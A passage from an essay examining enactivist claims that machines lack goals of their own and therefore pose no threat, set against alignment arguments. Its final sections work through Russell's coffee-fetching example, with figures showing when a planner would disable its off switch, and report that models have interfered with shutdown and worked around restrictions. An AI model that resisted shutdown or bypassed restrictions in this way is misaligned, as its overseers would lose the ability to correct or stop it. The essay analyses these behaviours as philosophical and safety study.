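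For these robots, Physical Intelligence started with a model trained on text and images and then taught it to move. Dreyfus would not have expected that order, because he believed, with Merleau-Ponty, that higher intelligence rests on the kind of bodily coping that people share with animals. The AI systems that proved long-open conjectures had never handled an object, which counts heavily against the idea that every intelligence must begin with a skilled body.

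A defender of Dreyfus could reply that such systems learned from the writings of people with bodies, and so rely on an understanding they could not have gained alone. That may well explain much of their competence, but it does not show that the next system needs a body, because it can learn from the same writings.

### If intelligence needs a body, people can build one

The essayist Venkatesh Rao has used a newer form of the argument to dismiss the fear of superintelligence. Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), accepts that AI can cause ordinary engineering disasters, including ones involving killer drones. He thinks the special fear of a superintelligent agent makes no sense, for the following reasons:

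1. Words such as "intelligence" and "intention" have a clear meaning only for a being with experience, one that there is "something it is like" to be, in a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel.
2. Experience of that kind requires an orderly world, which the being can divide into itself and everything else.
3. One way to get such a world is to have a body, in a particular place, that the being cares about preserving.
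4. Text and pictures from the internet do not add up to an orderly world, so a system trained on them could have at most a dreamlike jumble of experience.
5. Talk of a superintelligent GPT is therefore like talk of a superintelligent shade of blue.

Rao allows that a robot, or a system trained on well-structured sensory data, might be different, and that alignment could then become a real problem. He thinks reaching that point is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real, but gives no argument for that estimate.

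Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, focused on this concession in a comment that another reader copied beneath Rao's essay. He asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build AI systems with bodies, that such systems would not want to crush humanity, or that they would be unable to. Byrnes disagreed with all three. If a powerful AI needs a body, people can train one in a body, and he expects that they eventually will. He argued that nobody has yet worked out how to make such a system want what people want. He also expects that engineers will eventually run something equivalent to the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann at a hundred times its speed and copy it at will. The copies would not need robots, because each could have a simulated body.

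This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that there is nothing to fear because intelligence needs a body. It leaves open whether a body is needed, and it would not have satisfied Dreyfus, who thought that nobody could reproduce a human brain and body in enough detail. But developers built today's systems without copying a brain, so his doubt about copying one offers little reassurance.

Rao's first step is weaker than his concession, because he infers whether a system can act effectively from whether it has experience, and these are separate questions. He was writing about GPT-3, and thought that a system with so little grasp of the world might at worst resemble a confused person attacking strangers with a brick. Agents that are also built on language models can now do a day's programming, whether or not they have experience.

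### Maintaining a body

Rao and Byrnes both treat a robot as an example of an embodied system. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that embodiment does not mean having a body that moves. Choosing the next movement is the same kind of task as choosing the next word. A robot gathers its own data, which may help it learn faster, but its designers have already decided what it can sense and do. A program that never moved could learn the same things from a large enough set of recordings.

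A living body is distinctive, on their account, because it builds, repairs and alters itself, and would fall apart if it stopped. A phone can emit increasingly urgent warnings as its battery runs down, but running out makes no difference to the phone, which will work just as well once recharged. An organism that runs out of energy dies. Organisms can also develop new senses when these help them survive, whereas an image classifier will not become sensitive to temperature unless someone designs it to be, even if sensing temperature would improve its results.

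Beaulieu and Kriegman's best example of an artificial system with something like this ability is one that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution by passing current through it, and supplied energy for further growth only where the threads' output showed some response to sound. The threads became sensitive to vibration, although Pask had not built any component for that purpose. Beaulieu and Kriegman infer that a program unable to move through space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

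If they are right, neither Byrnes's proposal to train AI in robot bodies nor the model of a body that Dreyfus asked for would supply what living bodies have, unless the system had to keep that body going. They predict that other machines will be less flexible, but their argument does not imply that those machines must be weak or safe. They also observe that no language model will produce something other than language, such as salt water taffy (a chewy American sweet), without expert modification, even if producing it would help the model. Language models still produce only strings of symbols, but developers have since connected them to web browsers and other software, which can let a model order taffy for delivery.

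## Can a machine decide what is relevant in an open world?

A language model with a web browser still has to work out which things on a page matter to its task. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can do this in ordinary life, even one with a robot body. He holds that software only deals with a world its makers have defined, whereas living things must work out for themselves what their problems are.

### Small and large worlds

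Jaeger takes his terms from the American statistician Leonard Savage, who set out a theory of rational choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In one of Savage's examples, a person making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Three options and two possible states of the egg give six outcomes, which the cook can compare before choosing. Savage called a simplified situation like this a small world. He thought it would be ridiculous to plan a whole life this way, because nobody could list every option and everything that might happen.

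For Savage, a small world is a simplification someone makes to reach a decision. Jaeger treats it as the permanent condition of an algorithm, whose world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on. Every problem it can be given has a definite starting point, a definite goal and a finite set of computations that might connect them, although the search may take too long to finish. Adding sensors doesn't change this, because someone has to decide how to turn their signals into data. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and where it must define a problem before it can solve it. It can also change its way of looking at a situation, which Jaeger thinks an algorithm can't do because it has only one.

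But a fixed format does not determine the content, just as the alphabet does not determine what English books say. An AI agent with a browser reads pages that people wrote after its training, about events its developers never imagined. The developers chose only the form of its input and what its training rewarded. Jaeger therefore needs another reason to think that such a system can make nothing new of what it reads, and he had offered one in an earlier paper with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman.

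### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their argument on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what surroundings offer a creature. A step affords climbing, for instance. They think general intelligence requires finding new affordances, as people do when they stop a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxy rag and some duct tape. Their main example is an engine block:

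1. The block has no definite list of uses. It belongs in a car, but it could also be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or something to crack coconuts on.
2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. A description of the block as a paperweight would mention its weight and leave out its corners, which are what matter for coconuts.
3. An algorithm can only deduce things from what it already has. A planning program would find the coconut use if someone had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable.
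4. Nobody can supply all such facts in advance, because nobody can list the uses they would serve.
5. So algorithms cannot find new affordances, and AGI is impossible on ordinary computers.

A robot would be no better off, they argue. Suppose it must open a coconut with only the engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. Moving about at random, it may bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. It cannot tell that this matters and that "the block moved left" does not. If opening the coconut takes several such discoveries, and none of them brings a measurable improvement, the robot will succeed only by luck.

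The difficulty is real, because programs that learn from rewards learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long sequence of actions. But the third step describes planning programs better than trained neural networks, which nobody supplies with a list of facts. Roli and colleagues reply that the designers still define a network's world implicitly, through the training data and the score that the network learns to improve. Yet a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block also relies on having learned that hard edges break brittle things. It is hard to see why this knowledge should count as insight in a person who learned it from experience but as a ready-made answer in a machine that learned it from text.

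The fourth step doesn't lead to the fifth either. Nobody can list every English sentence, yet a simple program could produce any one of them, given enough time. Those sentences include a description of any use that a person can put into words, so a program that writes English could produce that description too. The hard part is picking the few useful sentences from all the others. Roli and colleagues would say that picking requires wanting something, and that nothing matters to an algorithm. Their argument then depends on goals, and the endless uses of an engine block add little support.

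### Relevance realisation

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, of the University of Toronto, calls picking out what is relevant "relevance realisation". People do it constantly without noticing. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Our Frame Problem* gives the example of making coffee each morning without considering whether an evil genius has poisoned the coffee pods.

Vervaeke set out his account in 2012 with Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who later worked on AlphaZero. They proposed that the mind balances competing strategies, such as exploring versus using what it already knows, or concentrating on one thing versus spreading its attention. No rule fixes the balance permanently, and it shifts as each strategy succeeds or fails. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, regards the account as incomplete because an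 engineer could build something similar into a program, and because it assumes a creature that already has goals.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm could capture the whole process of picking out what is relevant. Relevant things have no property in common that a program could look for. The thickness of water matters a great deal to a paramecium, a single-celled creature that has to drill through it as if through syrup, but very little to a porpoise, which needs a streamlined body instead. Searching for what is relevant leads to a regress like the one Dreyfus described, since choosing the limits of a search calls for another search. Rules of thumb shorten a search, but someone must first recognise which rule suits the situation. Since organisms plainly do pick out what is relevant, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the process is not computational, and they trace it to the way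 living things produce and maintain themselves. They accept that a program could imitate parts of it.

The regress of searches is a problem only for a system that has to search to decide what is relevant. A bacterium does not have to, because evolution has given it receptors for some chemicals and not for others. Training can do something similar for a neural network. In a language model, a step called attention weights each earlier word by how much it should affect the next prediction. Training shapes those weights, so no second program has to decide which words deserve attention. This shows that an algorithm can rank what matters to a task without an endless series of searches. It does not show that anything is relevant to the model for its own sake, because the model's developers chose the task.

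Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. This is only an analogy, because Jaeger and colleagues have no comparable proof that organisms can do what programs can't.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of complex systems. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* roughly as follows:

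1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough.
4. AGI is therefore impossible, and so is anything more intelligent.

What a complex system does next depends on a long history, not just the last step or two. Averaging its behaviour over time or over many cases loses information, so past data do not reveal a stable pattern for a network to learn, and a model's errors grow exponentially. Landgrebe and Smith apply this to conversation. They say nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. They think building an AGI is impossible in the same way as building a perpetual motion machine.

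William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, objects that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot": that nobody now knows how to model complex systems, and that nobody ever could. The second claim needs a proof, like the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean this mathematical kind of impossibility, but Rapaport finds evidence only for the weaker claim. When they deny that new mathematics could help, they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. The experts on complex systems they cite say in their own book that such systems are algorithmic.

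Rapaport also asks why an AGI would have to be perfect. People crash cars, miss puns and respond badly in emergencies. He thinks every model of the world has to leave things out, because a creature that took in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He does not accept that engineers must copy the brain, either. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who thinks a ladder is the only way to reach the moon and that no ladder could be long enough.

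The second premise also rests on a confusion between predicting a system and producing one like it. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next year, but a computer can simulate a day of realistic weather. Similarly, a program can hold a sensible conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said.

Landgrebe and Smith's book came out a few months before ChatGPT. Companies have since collected enough text to train models that converse at length on almost any subject. This is awkward for Landgrebe and Smith, who consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI and so must say that the models have not mastered it. Rapaport misjudged language models too. In 2023 he wrote that they only looked as though they could reason and plan, and he expected AGI to need hand-written symbolic programs as well. The strongest systems of 2026 are still neural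 networks, though in mathematics they often rely on a symbolic program to check their work.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

Jaeger has taken two positions on mathematics. His *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* lists intricate proofs among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms already beat people. But in the earlier paper, he, Roli and Kauffman argued that mathematical discovery depends on insights that no algorithm can have. They cited Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s and compared the work to stumbling around one dark room after another until he found the light switch in each.

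The second position now looks wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way of doing it would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems for which most computer scientists believe none exist. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Roli and colleagues could answer that the construction is still a combination of familiar symbols, but that is also true of every proof a person writes.

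On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Nobody has a version that people can follow. Alpöge's attempt at one, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

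Lean is a small world in Jaeger's sense, since its rules settle which steps are legal and when a proof is complete. A program could in principle find any Lean proof by trying every string of symbols in order of length, but it would not reach a proof of 17 million lines in the lifetime of the universe. Anyone looking for such a proof has to ignore almost everything the rules allow. The problem of relevance therefore clearly exists in a small world as large as Lean, and Claude helped to solve it there, although Jaeger says that small worlds do not have this problem.

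It is harder to say how much Claude contributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he started with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

Research inside an AI company is less clearly defined than mathematics, so success by AI agents there would be more direct evidence against Jaeger. His view suggests that agents should be better at writing code to a clear specification than at monitoring the training of a new model, because monitoring requires noticing which of many odd readings matters. The opposite result would be only weak evidence against him, since the two kinds of task may differ in other ways and staff may hand over only the tasks they expect an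 agent to manage.

### Who chooses the problem?

People had chosen most of these problems long before a machine solved them. The Riemann hypothesis carried a million-dollar prize. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea in algebra, after the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested it to him (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also made progress that year on the equations of fluid flow. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), they followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. An enactivist can fairly say that in each case a person had already seen which problem was worth working on.

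AI systems do choose what to work on within a large problem. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents spent eleven days turning Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's staff wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the intermediate theorems themselves and used a map of their dependencies to choose which to attempt next. Wiles had already proved the theorem, so the agents were not working on an unsolved problem.

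Another case from that August comes closer to what the critics have in mind. A member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a different result in number theory, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct". It offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The person prompting Claude was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement, according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools. So nobody had asked for this result or steered Claude towards it. But someone else had chosen the famous problem Claude was working on, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians then worked out how the result related to earlier research.

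A fruitful problem leads people to further work, and an AI result can do the same. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* describes mathematicians who built a new counterexample almost entirely by themselves, after getting the idea from an OpenAI model's refutation of another conjecture. But this shows only that the model's answer was fruitful, since the model had not chosen the question.

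Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested the choice of questions more directly in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They recruited 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a project on language models proposed by either a human expert or an AI system. In an earlier study, reviewers who saw only the proposals had rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts'. After the projects were completed, ratings fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the experts', which scored higher on many measures. The AI was better at proposing ideas that sounded promising than ideas that worked. However, the system dated from 2024, and today's systems are far more capable.

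### Results that would count against the critics

Jaeger makes a claim about performance as well as about minds. He says algorithms cannot compete with people when a problem is ill-defined or the information is misleading, and a suitable experiment could prove him wrong. The coconut is no longer a good test, because the paper may be in a language model's training data. But researchers could give a robot a workshop full of unfamiliar objects, designed after its training, and a task that takes several unobvious steps, with no credit for partial success. If it improvised as well as people given the same objects and the same time, Roli and colleagues would lose their main example.

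Testing whether an AI system can choose good problems would take longer. A mathematics institute could give a system a year and tell it only to do mathematics worth doing. The institute could then mix the system's questions with those of good mathematicians, remove the names, and see which ones specialists were still working on five years later. If the system's questions did as well as the mathematicians', it would be hard to maintain that algorithms can only solve problems that people have framed for them.

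The critics would have to accept such tests beforehand. Roli and colleagues say that an algorithm can discover only what was at least implicit in its starting point, and after any success someone could say that the discovery had been implicit all along. They also consider the objection that nobody could tell a good enough mimic from a real agent by watching it. They answer that their theory explains more about living things, such as how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for a biologist to adopt the theory, but it would not help the villagers in the path of the port authority's new quay, who have to deal with whatever the system does. The critics' claim about performance would gain support if AI systems kept solving the problems people set them while the questions they chose for themselves produced nothing useful.

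## Can a machine have goals of its own?

Jaeger would expect an AI system to choose poor questions, because he thinks no question matters more to it than any other. In his view, some questions matter more to living things because they have to keep themselves alive. The idea that all goals begin with staying alive has a history in both biology and philosophy, and its advocates often explain it with examples of very small organisms.

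### A bacterium in sugar water

The gut bacterium *E. coli* has no nerve cells, but it can find its way towards sugar. It swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. As it swims, its receptors in effect compare the amount of sugar around it with the amount a few seconds ago. When the sugar is increasing, the bacterium tumbles less often, so it travels further towards the sugar than away from it.

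Most people would say that the bacterium is looking for food. Many biologists would call that a figure of speech, since chemical reactions account for every turn. Enactivists take it almost literally, because the cell breaks down the sugar and uses the energy and materials to rebuild itself, including the receptors that led it to the sugar.

Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana coined the word autopoiesis for this kind of self-production in the early 1970s. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that make and break down its components. The components must keep regenerating the network and set the system apart as a distinct unit. In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs. A car factory is not autopoietic because it makes cars and buys its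 machines from other companies.

Organisms and candle flames both keep themselves going, but Jaeger explains why they differ. A flame does it by melting the wax it burns. An organism uses energy to build structures such as enzymes and membranes, which direct the flow of energy so that the cell can build more of them. Each structure depends on others to exist and helps produce at least one other.

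Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied under Heidegger, reached a similar view by thinking about metabolism. Unlike a stone, which stays the same stone by keeping its matter, an organism stays the same organism by exchanging its matter, and it is dead once the exchange stops for good. It is therefore free of any particular atoms but always needs new ones, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom". He thought that need, and with it concern, began with metabolism, because an organism exists only as long as it keeps doing something.

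Jonas also argued that people can recognise purpose in a bacterium because they know from their own lives what wanting to stay alive is like. This argument is weaker than his point about metabolism, because a person's familiarity with hunger is some evidence about a dog, which has a similar brain, but very little about a creature with no brain.

### From Kant to precariousness

The philosophical problem goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant called organisms natural purposes, meaning that their parts produce and sustain one another. A tree, for example, grows leaves that feed it. He thought people could not make sense of organisms without talking of purposes, but could never know whether those purposes were really there. He also did not expect a "Newton of the blade of grass" who would explain life by mechanical laws alone.

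Weber and Varela think later biology lets us go further than Kant. In their view, a cell that produces itself has a real purpose, which is to keep itself going. A second purpose follows, because things around the cell become good or bad for it. Sucrose, for example, is good for a bacterium that can live on it. Enactivists call the cell's evaluation of its surroundings sense-making.

Varela and Maturana originally described living things as machines that produce themselves, and denied that they had any purposes. Varela later changed his mind. Barrett, in a critique of this change, asks whether Weber and Varela restored real purpose to biology or only found a more sophisticated way to explain why organisms seem to have it. The question is hard to avoid because the definition of autopoiesis mentions only production and a boundary. Someone could accept that definition and still say that a cell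 persists without trying to, as a whirlpool does.

Later enactivists changed the theory considerably. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the main changes as extensions of the original account, and perhaps departures from it. In a 2005 paper, Di Paolo noted that autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a cell either produces itself or does not. By that standard, a bacterium in weak sugar water is doing as well as one in strong sugar water, as long as both survive, so it has no reason to swim anywhere.

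Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to detect that it is approaching the limits of survival and to change its behavior before it reaches them. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units. It is equally alive at 60 units and at 20, but an adaptive cell that has 20 and is losing more will change what it is doing. Conditions can therefore be better or worse for an adaptive cell, not just survivable or fatal.

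A thermostat, like a cell, corrects a drift towards a limit, but few people think it cares about the temperature. Enactivists distinguish them by precariousness. A cell falls apart if it stops renewing itself, whereas a thermostat that stops stays intact, like a phone with a flat battery. This physical difference is real, but it is a further claim that anything matters to the cell because of it.

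The bacterium is an awkward example for the theory. In 1969 the American biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. Later research found that a cell's energy level does affect its swimming, but the connection is looser than the enactivist account suggests. Since the bacterium inherited its receptors, much of what looks like its own evaluation of sugar evolved before it existed.

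### Jaeger's argument

Jaeger uses these ideas to argue that software will remain a tool. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Only a system that produces and maintains itself has goals of its own.
2. Programs do not produce themselves, and they receive their goals from outside.
3. General intelligence requires the ability to set one's own goals.
4. Programs will therefore not have general intelligence, however large they become.

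He then moves from intelligence to danger, and so to the no-threat claim:

5. Since programs have no goals of their own, people need not fear that one will escape control and pursue its own ends. The dangers come from what people do with AI.

Jaeger usually puts his conclusions in terms of likelihood. He thinks AI regulation is urgent, especially against deceptive uses, and wants designers to make sure that nobody can mistake a program for a living agent.

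#### Do only self-producing systems have goals?

Weber and Varela argue that a system that produces itself has purposes as a result. Jaeger needs the stronger claim that only such systems can have purposes, and human goals make that doubtful. Weber and Varela accept that a large animal does not produce itself in quite the way a cell does, and say that it inherits its autonomy through its nervous system. A mathematician's wish to prove a theorem is even further from metabolism, and people on hunger strike pursue a goal at the expense of their own metabolism.

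In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and treats human suicide as a tragic exception that takes great effort. But an animal that dies for its relatives is not maintaining itself. His explanation relies on natural selection, which can apparently give a creature goals that conflict with its own survival.

An enactivist could reply that only a creature with needs could have developed these other goals. Goals may well have begun that way on Earth, but that does not rule out other origins. Powered flight began with muscles, and engineers later achieved it without them.

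#### Whose goals does a program have?

Programs get their goals from outside, in the sense that people write the code and choose the training. Jaeger accepts that software can select among tasks without direct human intervention, but says it always acts on behalf of a person or an organisation. He says a language model has the fixed task of completing phrases by finding patterns in text.

Where a goal came from does not determine whose goal it is. A girl may learn to love chess from her grandfather, but her goal of winning is her own. Natural selection likewise gave the bacterium its attraction to sugar. Jaeger can reply that natural selection has no goals, whereas programmers do, so a program's goals are really the programmers' own. That reply works for a calculator, which does what its makers intended.

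It works less well for systems that learn. After researchers moved the coin, the agent walked past it to the coin's old position, because training had produced a goal that nobody chose. A process that shapes behaviour by its results can produce a creature or program that aims at something else. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people use contraception. The coin agent's goal was "imposed from outside" in the sense that training caused it, but it would be odd to say that the agent was acting on the researchers' behalf.

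Jaeger might say that the agent still had nothing at stake, since missing the coin could not hurt it. He would be right, and this is the best argument that its goal was not fully its own. But for people who have to live with such systems, it matters more which goal controls the behaviour and whether they can change it.

#### Does general intelligence require setting goals?

AI agents already set themselves intermediate goals, as the Claude agents did when they chose which theorems to attempt while working toward a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Jaeger means goals that do not serve anyone else's purpose. If general intelligence requires such goals by definition, his conclusion follows from the first two premises, but it has no bearing on how much a program can do.

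### Could a computer host a self-maintaining system?

An obvious objection to Jaeger is that someone might write a program that maintains itself. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of autopoiesis in 1974. In it, simulated particles moved around a grid, linked into a membrane around a catalyst and repaired the membrane when it broke.

Jaeger accepts that algorithms can imitate self-production, and gives as examples self-reproducing patterns on grids and programs that rewrite their own rules. He points out that none of today's AI systems works this way, and he doubts that even a program designed to do so would be alive. In support, he cites mathematical arguments, which he attributes to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others, that any simulation of an organism must leave something out, but he relies more on the separation of software from hardware.

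Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many different programs. A program does not build its processor, and people can store it, delete it and load it again without affecting how well it runs. In a cell, by contrast, the genes contain the instructions for making the molecules that read them. Those instructions are not enough to make a working protein, because a protein must also fold into the right shape, which it does only in conditions that the whole cell maintains.

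The point about storage is not decisive, because an organism can apparently survive a pause in its metabolism. Clinics freeze human embryos, which stops their metabolism almost completely, and some have developed into healthy babies after many years. The point about hardware is stronger. The membrane in the 1974 model held simulated particles together, but it did nothing to maintain the computer, which relied on people for its electricity.

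Now suppose the program pays the bill. It sells translations online and rents the computers it runs on for $500 a month. If it misses a payment, the hosting company deletes it. When its balance falls to $1,000, it has two months left, so it lowers its prices and looks for new customers. This program has to act to continue existing. It also detects when its money is running out and acts before it does, which is roughly what Di Paolo means by adaptivity.

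It still would not meet the full enactivist standard. The computers would survive without the program, whereas a cell's enzymes would not last long without the cell. The program also makes none of its own parts. Jaeger says that a machine would need to generate its own hardware to its own specifications before it could interact with the world as organisms do. The obstacles he lists are that nobody knows what kind of computer could have intrinsic goals, nobody has a general way of computing that doesn't separate software from hardware, and present materials are not flexible enough.

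These are good reasons to deny that the translation program is alive, but they give us little reason to expect it to be passive. It could lie to customers or resist deletion whether or not it manufactured its own chips. A dishonest company has no metabolism either, and the program would have the same commercial reasons to do these things.

#### AGI from a biology laboratory

Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. The prediction makes sense if AGI must have goals of its own and only self-producing matter can have them. Some early experiments point in that direction. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that brain cells in a dish had become better at the video game Pong when electrodes signaled the ball's position to them.

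If AGI means performance across most intellectual tasks, the evidence so far is heavily against Jaeger's prediction. The systems that write software and prove theorems run on ordinary digital hardware, and nothing from a biology laboratory comes close to matching them. Jaeger could reply that these systems are tools and that the race to build a real agent has not begun. That reply is consistent, but it makes his prediction a claim about which machines deserve to be called agents, which doesn't help us predict where very capable machines will come from.

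The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no threat. By Jaeger's own account, an artificial organism would have survival as its first goal and would behave in ways that nobody could foresee, even in principle. If it were also more intelligent than people, it would be what alignment researchers fear. His argument is therefore at most a reason to worry about laboratories that try to make artificial organisms instead of those that build today's AI.

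### Fetching the coffee

To support his claim that a machine without goals of its own is no threat, Jaeger argues that a program can affect the world only by influencing its users or through devices that people have attached to it. This was more reassuring when he wrote it in 2023. Influencing users was already a significant power, and companies now attach AI agents to email, web browsers, bank accounts and the computers that run other AI systems.

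Something can also do harm without having goals. A virus has no metabolism and cannot make its own parts, so it is not autopoietic and has no goals by Jaeger's standard. The 1918 influenza virus still killed tens of millions of people. But a virus does not plan, so someone might still think a machine would need a will to live before it worked against the people trying to control it.

Russell answers this in *Human Compatible* with a machine whose only task is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. Some invented numbers show how little the argument assumes. Suppose the machine succeeds 90% of the time if it stays on, but there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off first:

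- If it leaves the switch alone, it stays on 80% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those cases. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.
- If it disables the switch, it always stays on. Doing so costs it one percentage point of success, perhaps because the coffee shop is about to close, which leaves 89%.

A planner that compares only these two figures will disable the switch. Neither figure includes the machine's own survival, and the machine would also destroy itself if that raised the chance of coffee. With these numbers, disabling the switch is the better option whenever the chance of being switched off is above about 1.1%. Like the behaviour of Bostrom's pi machine, this is a case of instrumental convergence.

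Jaeger could object that fetching the coffee is the owner's goal, not the machine's. But the owner also wanted the off switch to work, and a machine can act against that wish while pursuing exactly the goal the owner gave it. The calculation is therefore the same whoever chose the goal, and whether or not the machine enjoys pursuing it.

He could object more effectively that the machine must first discover that the switch matters, which he thinks no algorithm can do in a large world. That would protect people if it were true. But it is a claim about what machines can do, and the argument from self-production does not support it. Someone could accept everything Jonas and Di Paolo say about living cells and still expect a lifeless planner to discover that the switch matters.

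The example assumes that the machine can plan, that its plans take its own off switch into account, and that coffee is its only goal. If it also gave enough weight to obeying its owner, it would leave the switch alone. If it were unsure what the owner wanted, it might treat an attempt to switch it off as useful information. The problem can arise without anyone giving the machine a survival instinct, but designers may be able to prevent it by changing the machine's goal.

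### Will competent self-protection come late?

On a more modest version of the enactivist view, machines could learn to protect themselves but will be bad at it for some time. The alignment researcher Abram Demski sets out an argument of this kind in *What, if not agency?* (2025), on behalf of Sahil, another AI safety researcher. Demski says the essay falls somewhere between Sahil's thinking and his own, and warns that possibly nobody endorses all of it.

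Sahil argues that moving a mind to a computer can change what its beliefs and desires are about. This is a reply to the common argument that a computer could have desires like ours because a person's beliefs and desires depend only on the computation in their brain, which a computer could also perform.

If someone copied your mind into a computer and placed it in a simulation of your bedroom, it would be unclear whether the copy's thoughts about its bed referred to the simulated bed or the real one. It would be just as unclear what the copy was caring for when it tried to look after itself. Your body works to keep its temperature within a safe range. The copy would try to keep its simulated body warm, although its survival depended on the temperature of a processor. It would feel pain in its simulated organs but none when the computer was failing.

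Sahil infers that AI systems will remain insensitive to their own physical condition for a while, even as they improve at other things. He compares them to people born unable to feel pain, who he says know they should look after themselves but lack the motivation. An AI system that was superintelligent in other respects might likewise know how to protect itself but fail to do so. Sahil accepts that models already resist shutdown to some extent, but he does not expect them to become highly skilled at it automatically as their other abilities grow.

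Demski has several doubts. He thinks a copied mind could redirect its concern with only a little work once someone told it that it was running on a computer. He sees no argument yet that skilled self-preservation should take AI systems particularly long to develop. He is also unsure about the comparison with pain. People who cannot feel pain may suffer more injuries because they do not notice them, in which case they lack information rather than motivation. An AI system could get such information from a temperature sensor. One reader of the essay suggested also training a system with objectives that depend on its processor's temperature or its battery, so that these would affect its behaviour much as hunger affects an animal's.

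Demski's doubts seem justified, because much of what a program would need to do to protect itself is ordinary technical work. Companies want AI agents that can monitor servers, make backups, spot a failing disk and move a service to another machine before it breaks. An agent that could do this for a customer's database could do it for its own files, without needing to feel anything about either. Sahil shows that software lacks the built-in care for its hardware that bodies have for themselves. But the coffee machine also lacked that care, and it still had a reason to disable the switch.

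Recent findings are relevant to this question but don't settle it. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported that several leading language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

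Neither finding shows that a model cares whether it survives. An agent that pursues a task only as a chess program pursues a win still has a reason to get past obstacles, including restrictions and off switches. The models may also have been imitating the many stories in their training data about machines that refuse to be turned off. Both explanations are compatible with everything enactivists say about living things, but both count against the no-threat claim, which implied that a system with no goals of its own would not behave this way.

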